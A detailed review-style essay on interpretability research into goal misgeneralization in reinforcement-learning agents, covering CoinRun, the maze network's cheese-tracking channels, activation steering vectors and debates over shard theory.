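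The 2021 analysis also suggests that the feature found in 2020 may have responded to a coin in its usual surroundings, perhaps a yellow curve beside a wall, rather than to coins in general. On ordinary levels, such a feature would look like a general coin detector. With the coin in the middle of a level, it might respond weakly or not at all, and other features might respond to the coin along with whatever was near it. This would fit all the findings, but so would a general coin detector that the later layers did not use. The experiment that Hilton suggested could have distinguished these two explanations.

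It therefore remains unclear whether these agents fail to recognise a moved coin or recognise it and run past. The coin may have had some influence, since Langosco and colleagues' agent did slightly better with a visible coin than with an invisible one. But none of the studies found a representation of the coin that worked wherever the coin was, or identified the part of the network that made the actor go right.

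### Interpreting a network on its training data

The label "coin" came only from images of ordinary levels, and more such images would not have corrected it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explanations can create an illusion of understanding when researchers check them only on the kind of data that produced them. They propose testing an explanation on data that keeps the supposed mechanism intact but breaks the competing shortcuts. A level with the coin in the middle tests a supposed coin detector in this way.

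Activations on training data may still reveal something about behaviour elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. As in CoinRun, two rules fitted the training data equally well. A network could check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or it could check that the brackets were properly nested. The researchers then tested the networks on strings where the two rules gave different answers.

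Some of the networks contained components that detected brackets that broke the nesting. Li and colleagues could identify these components using only strings like those in training, and networks that had them usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But they found this link by comparing many networks whose behaviour on the new strings they already knew. Hilton and colleagues did not have a similar set of CoinRun agents, some that pursued coins and some that ran right, so they could not check whether a coin feature predicted which of these an agent would do.

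The same study casts doubt on interventions tested only on familiar data. When Li and colleagues disabled the pattern in these components, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on the new strings changed substantially. The effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. In many networks the nesting rule became stronger, so the component that predicted the rule had been weakening it. Hilton and colleagues' edits passed their test on ordinary levels, which is good evidence of how they affect the agent's response to buzzsaws there, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if the coin were moved.

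## 2023: finding the cheese inside a maze-solving network

Mini and colleagues found a representation in a maze-solving network that tracks the cheese's location, something the CoinRun studies had not found for their target. They also showed that changing this representation changes where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these networks for their graded maze experiment, each with a different region for the cheese, from the single top-right square up to the top-right 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth, which was trained with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right 5 by 5.

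This network was trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, so it had to find the cheese to earn its reward. Its training mazes ranged from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, and in the smallest the region covered the whole maze. Training had therefore taught it a good deal about finding cheese, and it would be surprising if the network contained no trace of this. The network from the cleanest demonstration of the failure, which was always trained with the cheese in the corner square, might contain much less.

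Mini and colleagues chose the network because its goal had misgeneralized and it was large enough to be hard to understand, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Mazes also make behaviour easy to interpret, since an observer can see which destination the agent gives up when it chooses one turn over another.

### Predictions made before the results

The researchers wrote down predictions as they worked, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have expected it. Shortly before the first results came out on 11 March 2023, Alexander Turner (username TurnTrout), who supervised the project, invited readers to make predictions too, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*.

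The team wanted to test its own theory, shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, instead of a single objective. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it led to reward. The questionnaire therefore asked readers how likely it was that the network planned towards a single mesa-objective, had several goals activated by context, or had something weirder than either.

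Of the five readers who gave probabilities, four gave the single objective 10% or less and the fifth gave it 80%. Of those four, only one thought several goals was the most likely answer, at 60%. The other three favoured something weirder, though one of them mostly believed in several goals and doubted that anyone would find a clean structure in a neural network.

These forecasts are hard to score, because the team that favoured shard theory also decided what counted as several goals. Readers also estimated how likely the team was to conclude that the network combined a policy for reaching the cheese with one for reaching the corner. Most answers were between 60 and 85%, but one reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number.

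TurnTrout promised to publish the results even if they were unimpressive, and to post the team's own answers later. The 2023 paper does not include those answers, so its results can be compared only with the readers' forecasts. Some questions were factual, such as which maze features would make the agent more likely to take the cheese.

### When the agent goes to the cheese

The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. Because the mazes have no loops, there is only one direct route to the cheese and one to the top-right corner. The decision square is where these routes split. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and the agent's behaviour in that maze doesn't show which destination it prefers.

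Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the familiar 5-by-5 region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is also the accuracy of always predicting that it will.

The CoinRun agent generally ignored the coin, but the maze agent usually gets to the cheese it was trained to reach. Its goal misgeneralizes in only a minority of mazes, and in some of those it reaches neither the corner nor the cheese.

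The researchers then looked for features of a maze that would predict the outcome better. They tried eleven, ten of which were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner. They measured each distance both in a straight line and in steps along the maze. To turn distances into a prediction they used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of reaching the cheese as

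p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where x₁, x₂, … are the distances and b₀, b₁, b₂, … are weights fitted to the data. A negative weight means that a longer distance makes the agent less likely to reach the cheese. The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and tested the predictions on the rest.

Six distances beat the baseline when used alone, all with negative weights. Three of the six were stable when the researchers combined them: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

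| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |
| Both distances from the decision square to the cheese | 75.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner | 77.3% |
| All three stable distances | 82.4% |
| All six distances that were useful alone | 84.1% |

Stability matters because the distances are closely related. A cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between these two distances is 0.886. When two inputs nearly duplicate each other, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight without changing its predictions much, so the individual weights mean little. Mini and colleagues therefore repeated the six-distance regression on 2,000 random divisions of the data and kept only the distances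 whose weights never changed sign. (One table in the paper prints the weight for the straight-line distance to the decision square as positive. A minus sign has evidently dropped out, since the text and the other regressions contradict it.)

One forecaster had answered detailed questions about these distances and did well. They gave 90% to the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and 73% and 70% to the two distances between the decision square and the cheese. They gave only 32 to 35% to the distance between the decision square and the corner square, which turned out to be useless for prediction on its own. But they were most confident, at 92%, about the number of steps from the cheese to the corner, and the weight on that distance changed sign.

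A longer route might predict failure only because the agent picks each action at random according to its action probabilities, so more steps give it more chances to go astray, even if it is just as strongly drawn to the cheese. The questionnaire raised this possibility, and the same forecaster gave it a 40% chance of explaining the whole effect of step distance. Mini and colleagues checked by comparing two mazes with the same straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese but different route lengths. At the decision square, the agent was far less likely to turn towards the cheese in the maze with the longer route. This is only one illustrated pair, but it tests the agent's choice as well as whether it reached the cheese.

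The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is weaker. If an agent planned a route and discounted later rewards, its choice should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. In the main text, Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. But they are more cautious in the appendix, and leaving straight-line distance out of the regression lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. They also ran the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, with about 550 mazes for each. The weights for step distance and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13. The weight for straight-line distance to the decision square was zero in three networks and slightly positive in a fourth.

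### Several goals, depending on the maze

Mini and colleagues infer that the network has at least two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and that the maze determines which one it pursues. Using the three distances to predict its choice cut the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%, and they would not have helped if the network chose at random. Any method would make some errors, because the agent's actions are partly random and the researchers ran it only once in each maze.

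The pattern also fits the agent's training, in which the cheese was always near the corner and usually only a few steps from the decision square. The agent goes for the cheese most reliably in the mazes that most resemble the training mazes. Shard theory predicts this, but the prediction is not very distinctive, since almost any learned response might weaken as conditions differ more from training.

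The statistics do not show that the goals are separate. A single objective that valued both the cheese and being near the corner, and discounted each by the time needed to get there, would also lead to different choices in different mazes. Distinguishing this from two competing goals would require working out in detail what each explanation predicts and comparing that with what the agent does. The results do count against a single fixed destination, since the same network competently reaches the corner in one maze and the cheese in another.

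"Reaching the corner" may not describe the agent's goal exactly either. In one maze the agent heads up and to the right but settles well short of the corner, towards the bottom right. The forecasters who expected something weirder than a list of goals could reasonably cite this as evidence.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

To look for these goals inside the network, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway between the image and the choice of action. This layer represents the 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze as 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, a total of 32,768. The game grid is 25 squares across, so each activation corresponds to a patch of maze about one and a half squares wide.

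The researchers moved the cheese around a maze, plotted each channel's activations as a small map, and looked through the maps for channels that tracked the cheese. In channel 55, the activations were positive where the cheese was, and the positive patch moved when the cheese did. Ten other channels also visibly followed the cheese.

This experiment avoided the problem that undermined the 2020 coin feature, because only the cheese moved and the walls and corner stayed in place. The channels' activations also tracked the cheese's position when it was far outside the region where it had appeared in training.

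For this network, the result also rules out the explanation that the agent passes its target because it fails to recognise it in an unfamiliar place. Nobody had been able to rule that out for CoinRun. In the paper's opening example, the agent does not go to the cheese, although the plotted channel marks the cheese's position. Information about the cheese therefore reaches at least the middle of the network, though it might not reach the end.

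Mini and colleagues selected the cheese-tracking channels by eye and gave no numerical threshold, so another team might have chosen ten or fifteen. Visual inspection also finds only information laid out as a visible map. It would miss the cheese's position if several channels encoded it only in combination.

### Replacing the activations

The plots show a correlation. To find out whether the eleven channels affect behaviour, and whether they do so because of the cheese, Mini and colleagues used resampling. They wanted to test the claim that the only thing these channels pass on to the rest of the network is where the cheese is. The procedure has four steps:

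1. Take a maze, A, and generate another maze, B, with different walls but with the cheese in the same place.
2. Run the network on B and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on A, but when it reaches the middle layer, replace those eleven channels with the stored ones.
4. Let the network finish its computation and see which action it now prefers.

If the claim is right, the replacement should make no difference, because the channels from B contain the same information about the cheese as the originals. The researchers then repeated the procedure with a maze whose cheese was somewhere else, which should make the agent act in A as though the cheese had moved.

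Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different position changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same position.

The 40% does not imply that the other 60% were failures. Even an agent that always went for the cheese would change direction at the decision square only if the new position was down a different branch of the maze. An agent already going to the corner might also have no reason to turn. In Mini and colleagues' examples, stored activations from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner drew the agent to that position. When the activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually ignored that position and headed for the top right, much as it often ignores real cheese in the bottom right.

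The 11% is harder to reconcile with the claim, which implies 0%. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak effect through something other than the cheese's position, perhaps the layout of the walls. The channels' activations also came from a different maze from the rest of the layer's, a combination that would never occur in normal use, and this alone might have slightly changed the network's behaviour.

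A second version of the test, in the appendix, gave a weaker result. The researchers measured how much the replacement changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square of 30 mazes. As a control, they also replaced eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
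| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The control supports the claim in one respect. Putting the cheese in a different place produced a larger change than keeping it in the same place for the cheese-tracking channels, but made no appreciable difference for the other channels, so sensitivity to the cheese's position is not a general property of the layer.

But the difference between 1.26% and 0.88% is small, and most of the effect remained when the cheese location was unchanged. Replacing the cheese-tracking channels' values with ones that encoded the same cheese location still changed the agent's behaviour more than replacing the other channels' values did. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is somewhat weaker than they would expect if their claim were entirely accurate. They suggest that the channels they picked may have an unusually large effect on actions in general,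 and that an average can hide a few large changes at important squares.

The second suggestion is plausible because the mazes have no loops. Moving the cheese therefore changes the direction to it only from squares on the path between its old and new positions. An average over the whole maze mixes these few squares with many where the cheese's position doesn't matter, whereas the 40% and 11% come from the one square where it is most likely to matter. This can explain why all the percentages in the table are small, but not why replacing the channels had any effect when the cheese was in the same place. At most, the two tests support the claim that the eleven channels influence the agent partly by carrying the cheese's position.

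### Moving the agent with one activation

Resampling replaces 2,816 activations at once with values that the network itself produced. Mini and colleagues also tried a much cruder edit. They picked a place in the maze and set the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to +5.5. They left the other 32,767 activations in the layer alone and repeated the edit each time the network chose an action.

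The agent often went to the place the researchers had picked and ignored the real cheese, but not always, and some places were hard to send it to. The researchers chose the value of +5.5 by trying a range of values on one maze and keeping what worked. It is higher than the channel normally reaches when it marks real cheese, so the edit acts like an exaggerated signal.

Few of the forecasters had expected such a small change to be enough. They gave probabilities of 1 to 40% that the team could easily send the agent to a range of places by editing at most 0.01% of the activations. The edit changed one activation in 32,768, or about 0.003%. However, the final version of the question required this to work in at least 75% of mazes, and Mini and colleagues do not report their results in that form.

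### Scoring the edit

To measure how well an edit works, they needed a score for how strongly the agent tends towards a given square. The obvious choice is the probability that it walks straight there, which is the product of the probabilities of all the right moves along the way. But that product shrinks with every step, so distant squares would always score badly. Mini and colleagues therefore took a kind of average, the geometric mean:

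P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path to the square, and p₁, p₂, …, pₜ are the probabilities the agent gives to the correct move at each step. Suppose a square is four steps away and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The agent walks straight there with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.324. The score is the fourth root of this, about 0.75. If every move had a probability of 0.9, the score would be 0.9 whether the path had four steps or forty.

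For this test, the researchers removed the cheese from the mazes so that it would not add noise, then targeted every reachable square in turn. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one activation in channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Using a smaller value, +1.0, to edit one activation in each of the eleven channels raised the average to 0.695.

Both numbers are probabilities per move, not success rates. If the probability is constant over a ten-step path, 0.647 gives a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target, and 0.695 gives 2.6%. These percentages understate how often the agent gets there, because it can also arrive after a detour, which the score does not count. But they show that the gap between the two edits may be larger in practice than the difference in scores suggests.

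The score can also overstate how well an edit works. On a path of 20 steps with a single fork, an agent that makes the correct move 95% of the time in the corridors but only 5% of the time at the fork will almost never reach the target. It still scores 0.82, because the 19 corridor moves outweigh the one at the fork. The score is therefore more useful for comparing edits aimed at the same squares than for judging how well any one of them works.

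Mini and colleagues compared the edited network with the unedited one. On average, editing raised the score for squares at every distance from the path between the start and the top-right corner. But the scores after editing fell with distance, from about 0.9 on the path to less than 0.3 at 25 steps away. The network was also harder to steer in larger mazes.

One reader had anticipated this and was 75% confident that the team could not get the agent to the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes at least a third of the time, even by editing almost 10% of the activations. One of the researchers later guessed, without measuring it, that editing eleven activations would succeed in about half of attempts for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. If that guess is about right, the forecast was correct for the bottom right but too pessimistic for the top left.

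The edits evidently compete with a tendency to move towards the top right that the eleven channels do not control. The edits steer the agent most easily towards places near the route it would have taken anyway.

### Why real cheese works better

Mini and colleagues also scored the unedited network with real cheese on each target square. Real cheese drew the agent more strongly than any of their edits did. They reason that if the cheese affected the agent only through the eleven channels, editing those channels should work about as well as moving the cheese. They conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

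That is probably true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The edit produces one spike per channel, at a strength the researchers chose by trial and error, while real cheese produces a pattern of activations that the later layers learned to use. The edit might do worse only because it imitates that pattern poorly. A fairer test would copy all the activations of the eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the target square, as in the resampling experiment, and compare the path scores. If real cheese still worked better, the missing influence would have to come from outside those channels.

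Editing more channels worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even when the researchers made the single-channel edit stronger. This supports their description of the representation as redundant, with several channels carrying much the same information. Removing any one channel might therefore have little effect on the agent, even if increasing that channel's activation has a large effect.

### A map of the cheese or a goal

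Mini and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to locate goal representations inside a trained policy network, but the channels they found may not represent a goal. The channels mark where the cheese is, and an agent trained to avoid cheese would need the same map. Cheese is a goal for this agent because later layers turn the map into moves towards the marked square, and Mini and colleagues did not trace how those layers do it.

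The forecasters had faced the same ambiguity. The questionnaire asked whether the network would store some influence on its decisions in an obviously readable way, such as a positive activation at the place where the agent is trying to go. One forecaster gave a probability of 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, but only 15% if the signal had to appear just before the output. The channels the team found are halfway through the network, between those two positions.

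The +5.5 edit shows that the channels do more than record what is on the screen, since the agent will walk to an empty square if channel 55 marks it. In that sense, the channels hold a destination that the rest of the network can act on. But they hold it even when the agent is heading for the corner, so something else must determine whether the agent acts on it. The team also edited the network with steering vectors, including one for the top-right corner.

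## 2023: activation vectors that redirect the agent, and whether they explain its error

Mini and colleagues had to find a channel that followed the cheese before they could edit channel 55. Their steering vectors require less knowledge of the network. They run the network on two images that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. They add or subtract this difference at every step while the agent plays. If the difference captures something the agent pursues, this should make the agent pursue it more or less strongly.

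### The cheese vector

The two images for the cheese vector show the same maze with the agent on its starting square, one with the cheese and one without. Let A(m, c, s) stand for the 32,768 activations in the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, where m is the layout of the maze, c the position of the cheese and s the agent's starting square. Then

V_cheese = A(m, c, s) − A(m, no cheese, s)

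Whenever the agent chooses an action, the researchers replace the layer's activations A with

A′ = A + αV_cheese

and let the network finish its computation. With α = −1 they subtract the vector, and with α = +1 they add it. Mini and colleagues tried other strengths, but these made no appreciable difference.

On the starting square, subtracting the vector works by construction, because it cancels the first term and leaves A(m, no cheese, s), exactly what the network would compute if the cheese were missing. But the activations also depend on the agent's position, so the same vector is not guaranteed to work once the agent has moved.

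Mini and colleagues recorded the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting the vector lowered this probability substantially in many mazes and raised it in a few, by at most about half a percentage point. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements somewhat incoherent, so the result was not due to general disruption.

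Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it might change nothing, because it would only strengthen a signal that was already clear.

If this explanation is right, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place, whatever the walls look like. The vector from the maze generated from seed 0 did make the agent ignore the cheese in the maze generated from seed 795, where the cheese is in the same position. In general, vectors worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

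The explanation also predicts that subtracting the vector will have the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. The agent behaved the same way in both cases in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does.

A commenter on the original forum post was "pretty sure" that the agent simply stops seeing the cheese. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels would remove it from the picture, and the commenter expected subtraction to have the same effect in later layers while the network was still decoding the image. The commenter thought that the layer where subtraction stopped working would be where the agent began to plan.

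The structure of the network supports this. Each activation in a convolutional layer depends on only part of the image. According to Mini and colleagues, by the middle layer, cheese in a corner of the image can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and cheese in the centre about 100. If the agent is so far from the cheese that no activation depends on both, the cheese changes the layer's activations in the same way wherever the agent stands. If the starting square was also that far away, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. The method's success is surprising only when the agent is closer, and only then can its effect differ from that of removing the cheese.

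The vector therefore adds little to what was already known from the cheese-tracking channels. It also does not help explain the error, because the unedited agent usually reaches the cheese and subtracting the vector makes it ignore the cheese more often.

### The same method in the other networks

Turner later tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese placed in a region of a different size. Turner had avoided looking at these networks beforehand and had put the probability that the technique would visibly work on at least 7 of the 14 at 80%. It worked on nearly all of them, though the result was ambiguous for the network trained with a 2-by-2 region, which rarely moves towards cheese, and less clean for the 14-by-14 one.

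In the 6-by-6 network, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in seed 0. Grietzer's idea that the signal was already clear may still be right for the main network, but evidently not for every network of this kind.

The exception was the network trained with the cheese always in the corner square. It never goes out of its way for cheese, so the vector had no cheese-seeking to remove. This is also the network whose goal misgeneralized most completely. The method works only on networks that have partly learned the intended goal, and it can't show whether this one detects the cheese and ignores it or doesn't detect it at all.

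### The top-right vector

The team also wanted a vector that would send the agent to the top right. Turner had failed to find any further vectors in January 2023, and Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, had also looked for one. Grietzer then noticed that the agent was more likely to head for the top right when the furthest square it could reach in that direction was closer to the corner of the image. Turner used this observation to build a second vector. He gave the first attempt a 30% chance of working, and it worked.

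The two images show the original maze, m, and a version, m′, with an added corridor leading to the extreme top right. The agent is on its starting square in both, and the cheese stays where it is. The vector is

V_top-right = A(m′, c, s) − A(m, c, s)

(The formula in the main text of the paper has the two terms the other way round and leaves the cheese out of m′. The order here follows the paper's appendix, and Turner's post says that the cheese does not change.)

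In some mazes the unedited agent stops in a dead end below the corner, but with the vector added it reaches the corner. Mini and colleagues found that, across the same 100 decision squares, adding the vector raised the probability of the move towards the corner, but subtracting it did not lower this probability, and Turner could not explain why.

The effect does not grow steadily with the vector's strength. In seed 0, applying the vector at half strength had a minor effect, and applying it at full strength had a strong one. Five times full strength had little further effect. At twenty times, the agent became much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner.

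The vector often transfers between mazes, but sometimes only partly. The vector from seed 0 took the agent to the corner in seed 2. In seed 28, it seemed to make the agent go up and then right, without quite reaching the corner. With a vector from the small maze of seed 1, the agent navigated competently to the middle of the much larger maze of seed 60.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right, and that the vector raises it. But the vector may simply make the network respond as though the extra corridor were there, a simpler explanation much like the one for the cheese vector. On the starting square, adding V_top-right to A(m, c, s) gives A(m′, c, s), exactly the activations that corridor would produce. Grietzer had already noticed that the agent is drawn to such corridors.

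This would also explain why each vector works in only one direction. The cheese is already in the maze, so adding its vector would change little, while subtracting it would remove information about the cheese. The corridor is not in the maze, so its vector would have an effect only when added. The agent's trip to the middle of the seed 60 maze also makes more sense if the vector carries information about a corridor in a particular place, since a higher priority for the corner should not send the agent to the centre.

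A comparison like the one for the cheese could test this explanation. If the agent behaves the same with the vector as with a real corridor, the vector changes what the network perceives and is not separate evidence of a goal.

### Both vectors at once

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so each vector had the same effect as it did alone. They were surprised that the two did not interfere, since the network had not been trained to handle such additions.

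They present this as a way to combine changes to an agent's goals. The result suggests that the influence of the cheese and the attraction of the top right are at least partly separable. However, changes to two distant parts of an image would also be unlikely to interfere in a layer where each activation depends on a limited area. In the appendix, they report only that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere, and they illustrate this with a single maze.

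Researchers have since applied the technique to language models. In a later comment on the post by Mini and colleagues, Turner cited Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that Anthropic altered through its activations, as vindicating the idea.

### What the vectors leave unexplained

To explain the agent's error, researchers would have to remove whatever sends it to the corner. They tried the obvious method, subtracting the top-right vector, but it didn't work.

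The team found no set of channels for the corner comparable to the eleven that follow the cheese. The top-right vector does not identify such a set, because it can change any of the layer's 32,768 activations and does not show which of them matter.

The network might have no channels that track the top-right corner as some track the cheese. Cheese can be anywhere, so the network must have some way to represent its position, but the top right is always in the same direction. Later layers could favour moves that lead there without any channel marking it as a destination. The search was also better suited to finding cheese channels, because the researchers could move the cheese and watch which activations followed it, but they could not move the corner.

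### Channels for "up" and "right"

Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, studied the same network closer to the output, at the last convolutional layer, which is followed by only two fully connected layers before the choice of action. Betley made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels whose activations differed between them.

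Channel 121 differed most. In rotated versions of the two mazes, its activations summed to about 36 when the way to the cheese was up, and to between 1 and 10 when it was in another direction. Channel 73 showed a similar pattern for "right". Betley suggested similar labels for eight other channels, such as "left" and "down or left", but checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes.

To see what happened when the cheese was outside its training region, Betley selected mazes in which the agent was at the decision square and the channel's total was above 30.

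| Channel and position of the cheese | Its direction leads to the cheese | Its direction leads to the corner | Agent's most likely move is in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 ("up"), cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| 121 ("up"), cheese elsewhere | 39.1% | 60.9% | 95.1% |
| 73 ("right"), cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 73 ("right"), cheese elsewhere | 33% | 67% | 98% |

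The agent nearly always moves in the direction channel 121 indicates. This takes it to the cheese in familiar mazes, but more often towards the corner in unfamiliar ones. Betley also found that the channel was less likely to indicate the way to the cheese when the cheese was further from the corner, which agrees with the behavioural statistics.

Some of the contrast in the table may arise because the decision square tends to be closer to both destinations when the cheese is in its usual region, which Betley did not control for. The table also covers only cases in which the channel was strongly active, so 39.1% is not the share of all unfamiliar mazes in which the channel is right.

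Betley then tested whether channel 121 affects the agent's behaviour. He used 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so the agent rarely needed to go up to reach it. Setting channel 121 to zero increased the share of mazes in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The edit helped in 15.7% of the mazes and hurt in 3.5%.

This shows that the channel helps make the agent go up, and that going up was often a mistake in these mazes. But Betley had chosen mazes where a weaker tendency to go up was likely to help, so the improvement does not show that the channel represents the corner. In 42% of the mazes, the agent failed to find the cheese with or without the channel.

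The main limitation is that the layer is so close to the output that a channel indicating "up" may be little more than an early form of the decision to go up. In Betley's account, many components each add weight to some action, the last layers sum these contributions, and the agent goes to the corner if the total for that route is higher. This does not explain why the components respond to the route to the corner. Betley's "wild guess" is that the network first learned to go to the corner, then began learning to go to the cheese, and kept part of the earlier behaviour because training had nothing left to correct once it always succeeded.

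Betley also set 16 of the most important channels to zero at once. This substantially changed the agent's action probabilities, but the agent still went to the cheese in the maze shown. The information that guides the agent is evidently spread across many channels.

### Saliency maps and the corner as a stopping point

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the network's early layers and tested the agent's choices in mazes they drew by hand. In the first layer, they found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners, but none that responded specifically to the agent or the cheese. In a slightly later layer, several channels were active around the agent, but none responded specifically to the cheese. They suggested that the network might ignore the cheese because the cheese's position was so predictable in training.

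Their own later analysis counts against this suggestion. They treated each position in a layer as a list of numbers, one from each channel, and grouped similar lists. In the first layer, some groups corresponded to the cheese, so the network still had information about it there, although no single channel showed it clearly. The eleven channels in the middle of the network also show that this information survives beyond the early layers.

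Trim and Grayston also tested whether the agent heads for a particular place or just tends to go up. In a maze without cheese, it moved up with a probability above 80%. They then built a maze where the agent could go up but would get closer to the goal by going left. It went left with a probability of 96%. This is evidence against a simple rule of pressing up and right, though it comes from a single maze.

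In another maze, the agent was equally far from the cheese and the top-right corner, and moved towards the corner. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the corner was a subgoal, a place the agent goes first on its way to the cheese. If so, an agent that starts in the corner should continue to the cheese. They placed it there, with a straightforward path leading left to the cheese, but it went left with a probability of less than 10% and down with a probability of about 51%. The corner therefore does not seem to be a subgoal, at least in this maze.

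Saliency maps accompany these tests but add little. For the maze with two equally distant destinations, the text describes the activation near the cheese first as high and then as minimal. The action probabilities are easier to interpret.

### Competing goals

The team had set out to test shard theory, which explains the error as a result of competition between goals. In the discussion of the post by Mini and colleagues, Turner added that each goal consists of smaller circuits, or "subshards", that researchers can alter separately. Turner thought the team had found the shards it was looking for.

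Shard theory predicts that a researcher should be able to weaken one goal and leave the other intact. The cheese vector partly confirms this, since an agent that no longer responds to the cheese still navigates competently towards the top right. A commenter pointed out that Betley's account of components that push for different actions also fits the theory. Betley agreed, but had not had shard theory in mind when writing the post.

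The same prediction fails for the corner, because subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken the agent's attraction to the corner. This would be strong evidence against the theory if the vector were known to represent the goal of reaching the corner, but if it only represents a corridor, the theory has not been tested on this point.

Turner also argued that the network's training supports the theory, concluding that the agent had learned several goals, not all of which maximize reward by themselves. On one common view, training selects the policies that get the most reward, and inductive biases only break ties between them. The real agent does not always go to the cheese, though Turner thought this view predicts that it would, since an agent that goes to the top-right region still has to find the cheese once it is there.

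One commenter doubted that anyone held this view, since it would imply that networks simply memorize their training data. A more basic problem with the argument is that the agent's behaviour is compatible with selection for reward, and does not by itself show that the agent has several goals. A policy of going to the top-right region and then looking for cheese earns full reward in training, and the training reward does not determine what that policy does when the cheese is elsewhere.

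Members of the team also sketched a single objective that might produce the same mixture of choices. The agent gains value at every step for being near the top right, and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. It discounts later rewards and does not know that the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that this objective would predict the agent's choices in detail, but they had not done the calculation. A critic pointed out that the results are compatible with an agent that acts optimally for some reward function. Turner objected that people can nearly always find such a function after the fact, so assuming it exists does not help predict how an agent will generalize.

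### One goal and faulty perception

Alternatively, the agent may pursue only cheese but be wrong about where the cheese is. The cheese-tracking channels rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the agent doesn't notice cheese in unfamiliar places.

In a more plausible version, the fault is later in the network. The middle layer represents the cheese's position correctly, but the layers that convert it into a direction work properly only when the cheese is near the top right. On this view, channel 121 means "the cheese is up", and is often wrong in unfamiliar mazes. Betley gives a similar description, in which the last layers process a high value as evidence that the path to the cheese is up.

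If channel 121 gives the wrong direction in some mazes because it encodes the wrong location for the cheese, its activity should still depend on the cheese in those mazes. Researchers could test this by removing the cheese. If the channel stayed active, that would count against this explanation. The agent's behaviour suggests that it would stay active, since the agent still heads up towards the corner when there is no cheese.

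This explanation could account for what the agent does in mazes without cheese and after the researchers subtract the cheese vector, since an agent looking for cheese it cannot see should go where cheese has always been. But in Trim and Grayston's last test, the agent was already in the corner, with cheese elsewhere on the screen, and it still did not take the path to the cheese. If it was looking for cheese, its network must have failed to use information that was available in the middle layer.

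If a weak cheese signal caused the agent's error, strengthening the signal should increase cheese-seeking. Adding the cheese vector had no effect in the main network but increased cheese-seeking in the 6-by-6 network, so a weak signal may partly explain the error in some networks.

Perception and goals are not always easy to tell apart. A commenter asked Mini and colleagues why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that different channels seem to start cheese-favouring computations under slightly different conditions, so they do more than record a position. They also argued that any motivation must consist of simpler operations that do not look like motivation, and that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as redirecting its cheese-seeking.

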